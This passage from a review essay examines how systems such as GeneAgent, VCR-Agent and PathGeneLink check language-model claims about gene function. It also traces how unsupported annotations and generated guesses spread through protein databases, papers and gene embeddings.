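Another approach lets the model write freely, then checks the result. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for gene sets, using a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the prompt by Hu and colleagues. GPT-4 first names the process the genes share and explains its choice. It then breaks its answer into claims, such as that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a certain kind of signalling. For each claim, the system looks up the genes in some of 18 databases, including GO, KEGG and Reactome. GPT-4 compares the claim with the results, labels it "supported", "partially supported" or "refuted", and revises its answer. The process name goes through this check twice.

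GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims about 1,106 gene sets. By its own assessment, 84% were supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted. For most of the remaining 7%, the output contained no clear decision. At least one claim was not supported for 794 gene sets, and GPT-4 revised its answer for 703 of them.

The final names improved modestly. On a scale where 1 means an identical meaning, their average similarity to the curators' names rose from 0.689 to 0.705 for sets from GO and from 0.708 to 0.761 for groups of interacting proteins from cancer research.

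People also reviewed the decisions on 132 claims, from ten of the cancer groups, and judged 122 of them (92%) correct. The reviewers judged whether each decision followed from the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so a decision could count as correct even if the databases lacked the relevant fact. GPT-4 had refuted 28 of the 132 claims (21%), compared with 8% overall. Ten groups are too few to be sure, but the difference suggests that GPT-4 makes more unsupported claims about sets from experiments than about sets from GO.

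GeneAgent's main weakness is its reliance on databases that may be incomplete or unsuitable. Wang and colleagues found cases in which it rejected an accurate process name because the databases were too limited, and others in which it approved a wrong name after consulting an unsuitable database. None of its three labels covers a claim that the databases neither support nor contradict. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) proposes four categories: supported, contradicted, unsupported, and out of schema. The last is for claims that the database has no way to express.

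Without an "unsupported" label, GeneAgent would probably have refuted and deleted a correct guess about LENG8 in 2024, before the papers on its role appeared.

The checker can also make the opposite error when a claim names several genes at once, as GPT-4's sentence on ANKRD39 and eleven other proteins did. A database search on the whole group could return a strong match because of the well-studied members, and the checker might then approve the sentence for all twelve. To prevent this, the system would have to check each gene separately.

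### Checking the steps of a mechanism

A paragraph of biology is hard to check because its claims are hard to separate. *Towards Autonomous Mechanistic Reasoning in Virtual Cells* (Jang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes VCR-Agent, a system in which a model writes its explanation of how a drug affects a cell as a graph. Each point in the graph is one of twenty kinds of action, such as "binds to" or "regulates expression", with the molecules named. The connections show which action leads to which.

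VCR-Agent first retrieves information on the drug and the cell line, then has Claude Sonnet 4 write a report and turn it into a graph. Separate programs then check two kinds of action. One program uses Boltz-2, a model that predicts how molecules fit together, to estimate whether the drug binds the named protein. The other uses measurements from Tahoe-100M, a large drug screen, to check whether the named gene's expression changed in the stated direction.

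Before filtering, the average binding score was 0.725 for VCR-Agent and 0.657 for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The expression scores were 0.528 and 0.504, a difference smaller than the variation between cell lines. An explanation passes the expression check if at least one of its expression steps is correct, so nearly half of the explanations contained no correct expression step. According to Jang and colleagues, filtering then excluded 28.2% of faulty binding claims and corrected 87.3% of the expression steps.

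The expression check is strict because it compares the explanation with experimental results. But it works only where someone has already measured the effect, so it is better suited to filtering training data than to judging a prediction about an untested drug. Jang and colleagues used it to filter explanations for training, and a small model trained on the filtered set predicted expression changes better than one trained on the answers alone.

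The method has a large gap for gene–pathway links. It permits "modulates pathway activity" as an action, but the filtering doesn't check claims of that kind. The filtering removes only claims that the evidence contradicts and leaves all others unchanged. An explanation could therefore pass with an unsupported pathway between a verified binding step and a verified expression step. The verified steps might make the pathway look more credible.

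*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that helps diagnose rare diseases and checks pathways that its model cites. The model, Gemma 4 26B, runs on a local computer. It ranks 30 candidate diseases and may cite Reactome pathways in support of each. A program then looks up the pathways cited for the top candidate in a fixed network of genes, pathways and diseases.

The result was "tight" for 35.9% of 1,119 patients, meaning that a cited pathway was specific to a disease and fit the candidate. It was "loose" for 39.2%, meaning that the pathway included a relevant gene but was too general to point to the disease. For the remaining 24.8%, the model cited no pathways, or none that contained a relevant gene.

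Incomplete records limit this check too. The network covers 3,967 of the 5,250 disease-related genes, and most of the others are non-coding or little studied. Chen sensibly prevents the program from rejecting a diagnosis just because no pathway fits. But the ranking formula still adds 0.15 for a tight match and 0.05 for a loose one to a score that otherwise runs from 0 to 1. A disease whose gene is missing from Reactome can't receive either bonus, so the formula favours diseases with well-studied genes.

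Gemma then outputs a verdict based on the pathway result and on how well the patient's symptoms match those of the disease. The top diagnosis was correct for 51.4% of the patients when the verdict was "confirm" and for 12.1% when it was "refute". The verdict is informative, but nearly half of the confirmed diagnoses were wrong. These results also don't show how much the pathway check contributed, because the verdict depended on the symptoms too.

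Chen applied a stricter rule to the summaries that Gemma wrote for doctors. Every symptom, gene and disease identifier had to appear in the system's own records. Gemma had two attempts, and only 24.9% of the summaries passed. For the other patients, the program substituted a fixed template. The template is a safe fallback, but the low pass rate shows how often a model of this size departs from its evidence when it writes prose. The rule also can't detect a false link between two real identifiers.

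### Asking a narrower question

Part of the problem is that one question can require several judgements at once. In *PathGeneLink*, Beniwal, Chang and colleagues (2026) split one such question in two. The question was how a gene's activity relates to how tumour tissue looks under a microscope, for example whether low CDH1 activity goes with tumour cells that have separated from each other.

Researchers first had a model propose general assumptions that name no gene, such as that low activity of the genes that build junctions between cells is associated with separated cells. The system searched the literature for support, and a separate model run graded each assumption on the evidence found. Of 551 candidates, it rated 125 established, 260 supported, 122 weak and 44 ungrounded. The instructions define "ungrounded" as unsupported by the retrieved evidence, not as proof that the relationship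 is absent. Clinicians then reviewed 333 assumptions and kept 256, 30 of them after changes. They rejected the other 77, so a favourable grade from the model did not replace expert review.

For an individual gene, the model only has to decide whether the gene belongs to the class that the assumption describes. The prompt fixes the order of the work:

1. State what a gene must do to belong to the class, before considering this gene.
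2. Quote the database text that bears on it.
3. Explain in one sentence whether the quotation meets the criterion.
4. Choose a verdict: member, broad overlap, incidental, opposite direction or unrelated.

"Broad overlap" is for genes that merely belong to the same family or broad pathway. In the gene-set essays, GPT-4 often had no other basis for a link. A second, more capable model then tries to refute every positive verdict. If the databases contain nothing on a gene, the prompt states that the gene can't belong to any class.

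Beniwal and colleagues compared four prompts on 379 pairs of genes and assumptions, with a clinician's judgements as the reference.

| Information in the prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Gene evidence | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Reviewed assumption | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gene evidence and reviewed assumption | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Database text about the gene made almost no difference by itself. The reviewed assumption made a large difference, and adding the gene evidence to it helped further. As with CORE's paired results for and against an effect, the model seems to need evidence that bears directly on the decision.

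The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the assumption. The clinician had judged only whether the gene belonged to the class, and the model answered that same question only when the prompt included the assumption. Otherwise, it had to judge the whole link between gene and tissue. The test also covered only 12 genes, all well studied, and one clinician provided all the reference answers. Beniwal and colleagues do not establish how much the evidence would help with less-studied genes.

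The verdicts also have no "unknown" option. If nothing in the record is relevant to the criterion, the instructions point the model to "unrelated". ANKRD39 would then get the same label as a gene that experiments have shown to do something else. The prompt for grading assumptions, by contrast, avoids this confusion.

### Asking the model to label its claims

The simplest remedy would be to tell a model to label each claim as established, inferred or unknown. Basu (2026) tested a similar instruction in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, using software assistants that search email or the web. Basu prompted the models to tag every factual claim by its source: direct output from a tool, an inference from that output, a comparison, an outside source, a search that found nothing, or no evidence. About 92% of Claude's responses included the tags, as did 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from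 open models. The system treats a response without tags as having no evidence.

These percentages measure only whether the models supplied tags, not whether the tags were right. Basu therefore has a program compare the tags with a record of every tool call. The model can't alter this record. For example, a claim that a search found nothing passes only if the recorded result is empty. In 1,800 test scenarios, most with planted errors, the system caught 91.3% of false claims that nothing had been found and 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened.

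The statement that a gene has no known function is a claim about the result of a search. A reader can trust it more if the model's answer includes the search terms, the date and the empty result. The Gene Ontology's ND ("no biological data available") code works in a similar way.

Tags for inferences are harder to check. Basu's program confirms that the facts behind an inference exist, but not that the conclusion follows from them. GPT-4's claim that SHKBP1 links WNK kinases to a cullin 3 ligase would probably pass if the model had tagged it as an inference, because SHKBP1 does bind cullin 3. The tag would still help, because readers would know that nobody had shown the link itself.

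A program can also assign the labels. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a claim is "speculative" if its evidence score is below 0.05. One way for a claim to count as "probable" is to have an evidence score of at least 0.35 and a stated confidence of at least 0.45. The model's stated confidence can therefore help raise the label, which is risky when a model states high confidence without good grounds. According to the proposal, the labels don't establish that a source supports the claim or that the claim is correct.

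Münch and colleagues ran the closest biological test of self-assessment, in which models could rate their knowledge of bacteria as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA". They tried three versions of the prompt on invented names. With the shortest, a small Llama 3 model claimed knowledge of 98% of the names. A longer version explicitly told it to answer "NA" if a name was not real, but the rate was still 97.5%. It fell to 74% only with the longest version, which also defined each level in concrete terms, such as the number of scientific articles. Larger models rarely claimed knowledge of the invented names with any version.

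On real species, the ratings depended heavily on the model. All 22 models tested agreed on only 91 of 3,884 species. GPT-4 rated its knowledge as extensive for 111 species, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did so for 1,391. Higher ratings went with more accurate answers about the species' traits, so a user could rank one model's answers by rating, but the same rating doesn't mean the same thing from different models.

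Jung and Gonen found that models that abstained more often on invented terms also tended to abstain more often on real ones. A test of labels should therefore include well-studied genes, to count how often the model marks a known function as unknown.

Protein naming provides some evidence that developers can train a model to mark what is not known. ProtNLM is a language model that proposes names for proteins based on their sequences. According to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, a newer version replaced many of the hallucinated names with "uncharacterized protein". The review doesn't report how many correct names this version also replaced.

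None of these studies had curators check a model's labels on claims about gene function. Such a test would be fairly easy to run with well-characterized genes like MMACHC and uncharacterized ones like ANKRD39.

### Which failures get through

The methods catch different errors, and some of them cause errors of their own.

| Failure | What catches it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| An invented reference | Numbered findings in Affinage | A real paper about the wrong gene |
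| A pathway that doesn't include the gene | Database checks in GeneAgent and CausalOdyssey | A claim about several genes that is true of most of them |
| A step that a measurement contradicts | VCR-Agent's expression check | Any step without a measurement, including pathway activity |
| A function taken from a related gene | PathGeneLink's "broad overlap" verdict | A mix-up in papers that discuss both genes |
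| An account of a gene with no known mechanism | Affinage with Opus 4.6 or later | The same pipeline with Opus 4.5 |
| An inference stated as fact | Source tags, if the model applies them correctly | An openly tagged inference that doesn't follow from its premises |
| Loss of a true link that nobody has recorded | None of these methods | Affinage, GeneAgent and PathGeneLink can all omit or reject it |

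For a biologist who wants to know what experiments have shown, Affinage's approach is the best tested of these, and its blank records are useful in themselves. It is less suitable for someone looking for a hypothesis, because it removes guesses instead of labelling them. VCR-Agent has the opposite problem because it keeps unsupported pathway steps without marking them.

A combined system could keep experimental findings separate from proposed links. One model would write the account from the findings, as in Affinage. Another would list further links, giving for each the step it assumes, the evidence for that step and a record of the search that found no direct support. A database check could then relabel a link without deleting it. Each of these parts exists in some form, but nobody has yet tested them together on little-studied genes.

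## What happens when an unmarked guess is passed on?

A biologist who asks a model about ANKRD39 knows that the answer came from a model, but a colleague who later reads the same claim in a paper or database may not. An unsupported link could pass from a generated paragraph into a paper, then into a database and another model's input, and finally influence which experiment a laboratory does. Each step has happened to some kind of error or generated text, but nobody appears to have followed a single generated gene–pathway link through all of them.

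### Labels that databases copied

The closest precedent, which is older than language models, is the way programs label proteins in databases. Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of known proteins, so programs label most of the rest by copying the label of a similar protein. Each new entry can then be the source for the next one. Wrong labels spread this way, and a correct label becomes wrong if a program copies it to a related protein with a different function. Gilks, Audit and colleagues first published a probability model of this spread in 2002, and later applied it to databases arranged in levels in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*.

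Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured the errors in 37 enzyme families that experiments had characterized in detail. They took 7,255 protein entries with these families' labels from four databases. They counted an entry as mislabelled if its sequence did not fit the superfamily (the wider group of related enzymes), did not fit the family, lacked the amino acids that the reaction requires, or scored too low on a statistical model of the family. As a check, they used 27 proteins that laboratories had characterized in the meantime, and the procedure had classified 26 of them correctly.

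In the three databases that relied mainly on automatic labels, the average error rate was between 5% and 63%, depending on the enzyme superfamily. In Swiss-Prot, which curators maintain by hand, it was close to zero for most families. The share of wrong labels among new entries in NR, a large archive of protein sequences, rose from almost none in 1993 to about 40% in 2005. These enzymes are harder to label than most because close relatives catalyse different reactions, so the rates don't apply to the databases as a whole. But *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* reports later laboratory tests of 122 proteins from another class of enzymes, and infers that at least 78% of that class may have the wrong label.

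In NR, 85% of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. For example, the evidence might have supported placing a protein in a superfamily, but the label gave one specific reaction. GPT-4 similarly went beyond its evidence when it extended the role of a few KCTD proteins to the whole family. Some of the wrong labels contained a warning such as "predicted" or "likely", but Schnoes and colleagues ignored these words because they had no fixed meaning and were hard for a computer to classify.

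When the team rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong labels in NR, 96% were unchanged and submitters had corrected only three. NR preserves entries as their submitters wrote them, so its maintainers usually can't correct a label themselves. One soybean protein still had the wrong label, including in Swiss-Prot, even though a laboratory had shown that it is a different enzyme.

Copying rarely leaves a trace, but in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015) found the misspelling "Putaitve" in 99 protein entries, though many came from a single genome project. A more serious case began in May 2010 with a fungal protein whose entry wrongly included aconitase, an enzyme of energy metabolism. Between 2012 and 2014, the same name appeared on four related proteins in other fungi, none of which seems related to aconitase.

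Errors also pass from databases into papers and back. Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, traced one such error about enzymes that act on ureidoglycolate, an intermediate in the breakdown of purines (components of DNA and RNA). Databases recorded that some of these enzymes release ammonia, but the team's experiments showed that they release urea. One protein structure was published with the wrong reaction.

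Researchers disagree about how much damage this has done. Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) write in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that database errors seem to have had a limited effect on computational biology, perhaps because researchers do follow-up experiments. They add that such experiments are expensive and that few people have tried to measure the errors. In 2017, UniProt had 214,000 proteins with a unique enzyme code, but experiments supported the code for only about 7,000 of them, so most of the codes depended on computation.

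### Predictions for 453 bacterial proteins

Machine learning has already assigned unsupported functions to proteins on a large scale. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (2023), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on 22 million enzyme sequences. It predicts a protein's EC number, a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme catalyses, from the protein's sequence, but doesn't write an explanation. The team used it to label 464 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins and tested three in the laboratory. All three showed the predicted activity.

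de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, then compared 453 of the predictions one by one with databases and the literature.

| Verdict | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the existing record | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
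| Uncertain | 42 |
| Published evidence speaks against it | 119 |
| Implausible repetition of the same code | 126 |

Excluding the predictions that repeated an existing record or were vaguer than it leaves 290. Only three of these were confirmed, and the reviewers rejected 245 (84%). The case against the 126 repetitions is less direct but still fairly strong. It rests mostly on the proteins' families, not on an experiment with each protein. For example, the network labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, but none of them resembles that family, and experiments had established other functions for 8 of them.

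Some errors were obvious to anyone who knew the organism. The network assigned one protein the function of making mycothiol, a molecule that *E. coli* doesn't produce. The bacterium also lacks the other enzymes in that pathway.

Of the three predicted functions tested in the laboratory, de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted one, rejected the one for the protein YciO and considered the third uncertain. YciO carried out the same reaction as its relative TsaC, but more than 10,000 times more slowly, and earlier experiments in living cells had shown that it can't perform TsaC's function. A test prompted by a guess can therefore appear to confirm the guess if it shows only what a protein can do in a test tube. In YciO's case, a machine-made link also determined what a laboratory tested.

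Kim and colleagues had written that their predictions needed experimental validation and could serve as candidates for review. They don't appear to have published a reply to the critique.

*Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) reports that the original paper had about 22,000 views and was in the top 5% of research for online attention, while the critique, then a preprint, had only a fraction of that attention. Readers who find the predictions may therefore never come across the correction.

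### Gene descriptions as input for other models

The generated claim about ANKRD39 is already in the scientific literature, because Hu and colleagues published GPT-4's essay in full. They clearly identified it as GPT-4's output, but a program that only counts which names appear together could still record a connection between ANKRD39 and cullin–RING ligases.

Generated text has also entered databases. *InterPro*, a paper on the protein-family database of that name, explains that PANTHER, one of the database's largest sources, supplies no descriptions of its families. Writing them by hand is slow, so InterPro uses language models. Pop and colleagues praise the prominent notices that mark these summaries as generated. Visitors to the page see the notice, but users of another program see it only if that program copies it along with the text.

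The program GenePT reuses NCBI's gene descriptions by converting each one into an embedding (a vector of numbers). *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space* explains that GenePT then represents a cell as the average of its genes' vectors, weighted by how active each gene is. If a description contains the word "predicted", GenePT encodes that word in the same vector as the rest of the text, so a later user can't read it as a warning.

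The effect of a wrong description depends on how the next model uses the vector. If ANKRD39 had 0.1% of the weight in a cell's average, an error in its vector would be reduced to 0.1% of its size. But a model that makes a prediction about ANKRD39 itself would receive the whole error. *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development* describes models that make predictions about individual genes, using 425 numbers per gene, 256 of them from GenePT.

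Corrections to a source can also fail to reach people who use data derived from it. GenePT's developers released precomputed vectors, and *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* reports using them unchanged. Vectors computed while NCBI still displayed its prediction about ANKRD39 would keep that prediction after NCBI removed it. Researchers may also discard the dates that show a summary's age. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* reports removing notes such as "provided by RefSeq, Jul 2008" as irrelevant before converting NCBI's summaries into vectors. For MMACHC, such a date is the best clue that the words "is not known" are out of date.

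These cases show that text about genes gets passed on, but they do not show that a language model's guess has already distorted a result. Most of NCBI's summaries were not written by language models.

Research agents use such text more directly. GeneAgent looks genes up in databases to check its own claims, and a program could query Affinage's accounts in the same way. If a guess got into one of those databases, GeneAgent might label a claim "supported" only because an earlier model had made it. Some models are also trained on generated explanations, as SynthPert was on rationales that were partly wrong. Pop and colleagues point to work on text and images in which models trained repeatedly on their own output became less reliable. They consider it an open question how far this applies to biology.

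### Three links that are each 80% likely

An experiment often depends on several links at once. Suppose a generated explanation of a disease has three steps: a gene's product activates an enzyme, the enzyme switches on a pathway, and the pathway damages a tissue. Assume that each step is 80% likely to be true and that the steps are independent. The probability that all three are true is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

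or about 51%. Each step looks like a good bet, but the whole explanation is hardly better than a coin toss. To make it 80% likely, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

The steps of a generated explanation may not be independent. If a model has confused two genes, several steps can be wrong for the same reason. If three steps each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how they are related. Even if one step is false, the gene might still contribute to the disease by another route.

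Marking the guesses changes what a laboratory should do. If experiments have firmly established two of an explanation's three steps and the third is a guess with an 80% chance of being right, the whole explanation is about 80% likely, and the third step is the one to test. If all three steps are presented as established facts, the laboratory has no reason to start with the third and might instead run a costly animal experiment that depends on all three.

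If three databases copy a guess that is 80% likely to be right from the same source, it is still 80% likely to be right. But someone who mistakes the copies for independent evidence will be more confident than the single guess justifies.

### Would a biologist notice?

The experts who flagged speculative leaps in HypoKG were looking for them. None of the gene studies measured whether experts notice an unsupported step while reading for another purpose, or whether people accept a wrong answer more often when it comes with an explanation. Sharpton and colleagues warn that visible reasoning may encourage unwarranted trust, but they report no experiment testing this.

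A suitable experiment would give biologists answers about little-studied genes, some with a planted unsupported link. Half the biologists would see only the answers, and half would also see fluent explanations. If those who saw the explanations accepted more of the wrong answers but no more of the right ones, the explanations would be increasing their trust without improving their judgement.

According to Thomas, de Crécy-Lagard recognized the error about YciO because she had studied the protein more than a decade earlier. This case suggests that catching an error can depend on a single well-informed reader, and there may be no such reader for a gene like ANKRD39.

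### Precautions that would catch an unsupported link

Sharpton and colleagues propose that researchers first write prompts that reduce errors, then check the output as closely as the remaining risk requires. The risk depends on whether anyone can check the output independently, whether the researcher knows enough to recognize an error, and how much harm an error would do. Spot checks are enough for low-stakes answers within the researcher's field. Work for publication needs systematic checking, and answers beyond the researcher's expertise need review by an outside expert.

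This is a sensible way to divide limited time, but the harm an error could do may change after the check. A pathway suggested during brainstorming needs only a quick look. If a colleague later copies it into a grant application, an error could do more harm, and the colleague may not know that nobody has checked the pathway properly.

The specific precautions differ in how well they would work on a gene–pathway link.

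| Advice from Sharpton and colleagues | Likely effect on an unsupported link |
|---|---|
| Restrict the model to supplied papers and give it a fixed entry for missing information | Makes a gap visible, unless the model fills the field anyway |
| Try the prompt on a case with a known answer | Exposes gap-filling if the test case is a gene with an empty record |
| Run the prompt several times | Catches a guess that changes, but not one that recurs |
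| Compare models from different companies | Disagreement is a useful warning, but models may make the same guess from a gene's name |
| Read every cited paper | Catches a reference that supports only part of a sentence |
| Check the premises as well as the logic | Catches an assumed step if the reader searches for evidence of each one |

Checking the premises is the most relevant of these, because an explanation can be logical and still contain an unsupported link. It also takes the most work. A fixed entry for missing information takes much less work and gives the model a way to decline to explain a single gene, an option that the prompt by Hu and colleagues lacked.

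Sharpton and colleagues advise researchers to suspect an unfamiliar citation in their own field, since they would normally know the main papers. This warning sign is less useful for little-studied genes, because the only paper on an obscure gene may well be unfamiliar and still be real.

Sharpton and colleagues tested 24 of the framework's prompts on six models and reviewed the results themselves. They describe this as an internal check, not a benchmark, and did not measure how many unsupported gene–pathway links the precautions catch.

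A claim also needs a label that stays with it after the first reader has checked it. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, recommend distinguishing four statements about a gene: that it is present, that it has a predicted function, that experiments have validated the function, and that it matters in disease. Schnoes and colleagues favour evidence codes, which programs can read and pass on more reliably than a word such as "likely".

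Pop and colleagues argue that a record should also identify the data behind each inference. For GPT-4's claim about ANKRD39, those data would include the cluster of interacting proteins and the automatic prediction of ubiquitin transferase activity. If curators later withdrew that prediction, they could find every claim that depended on it.
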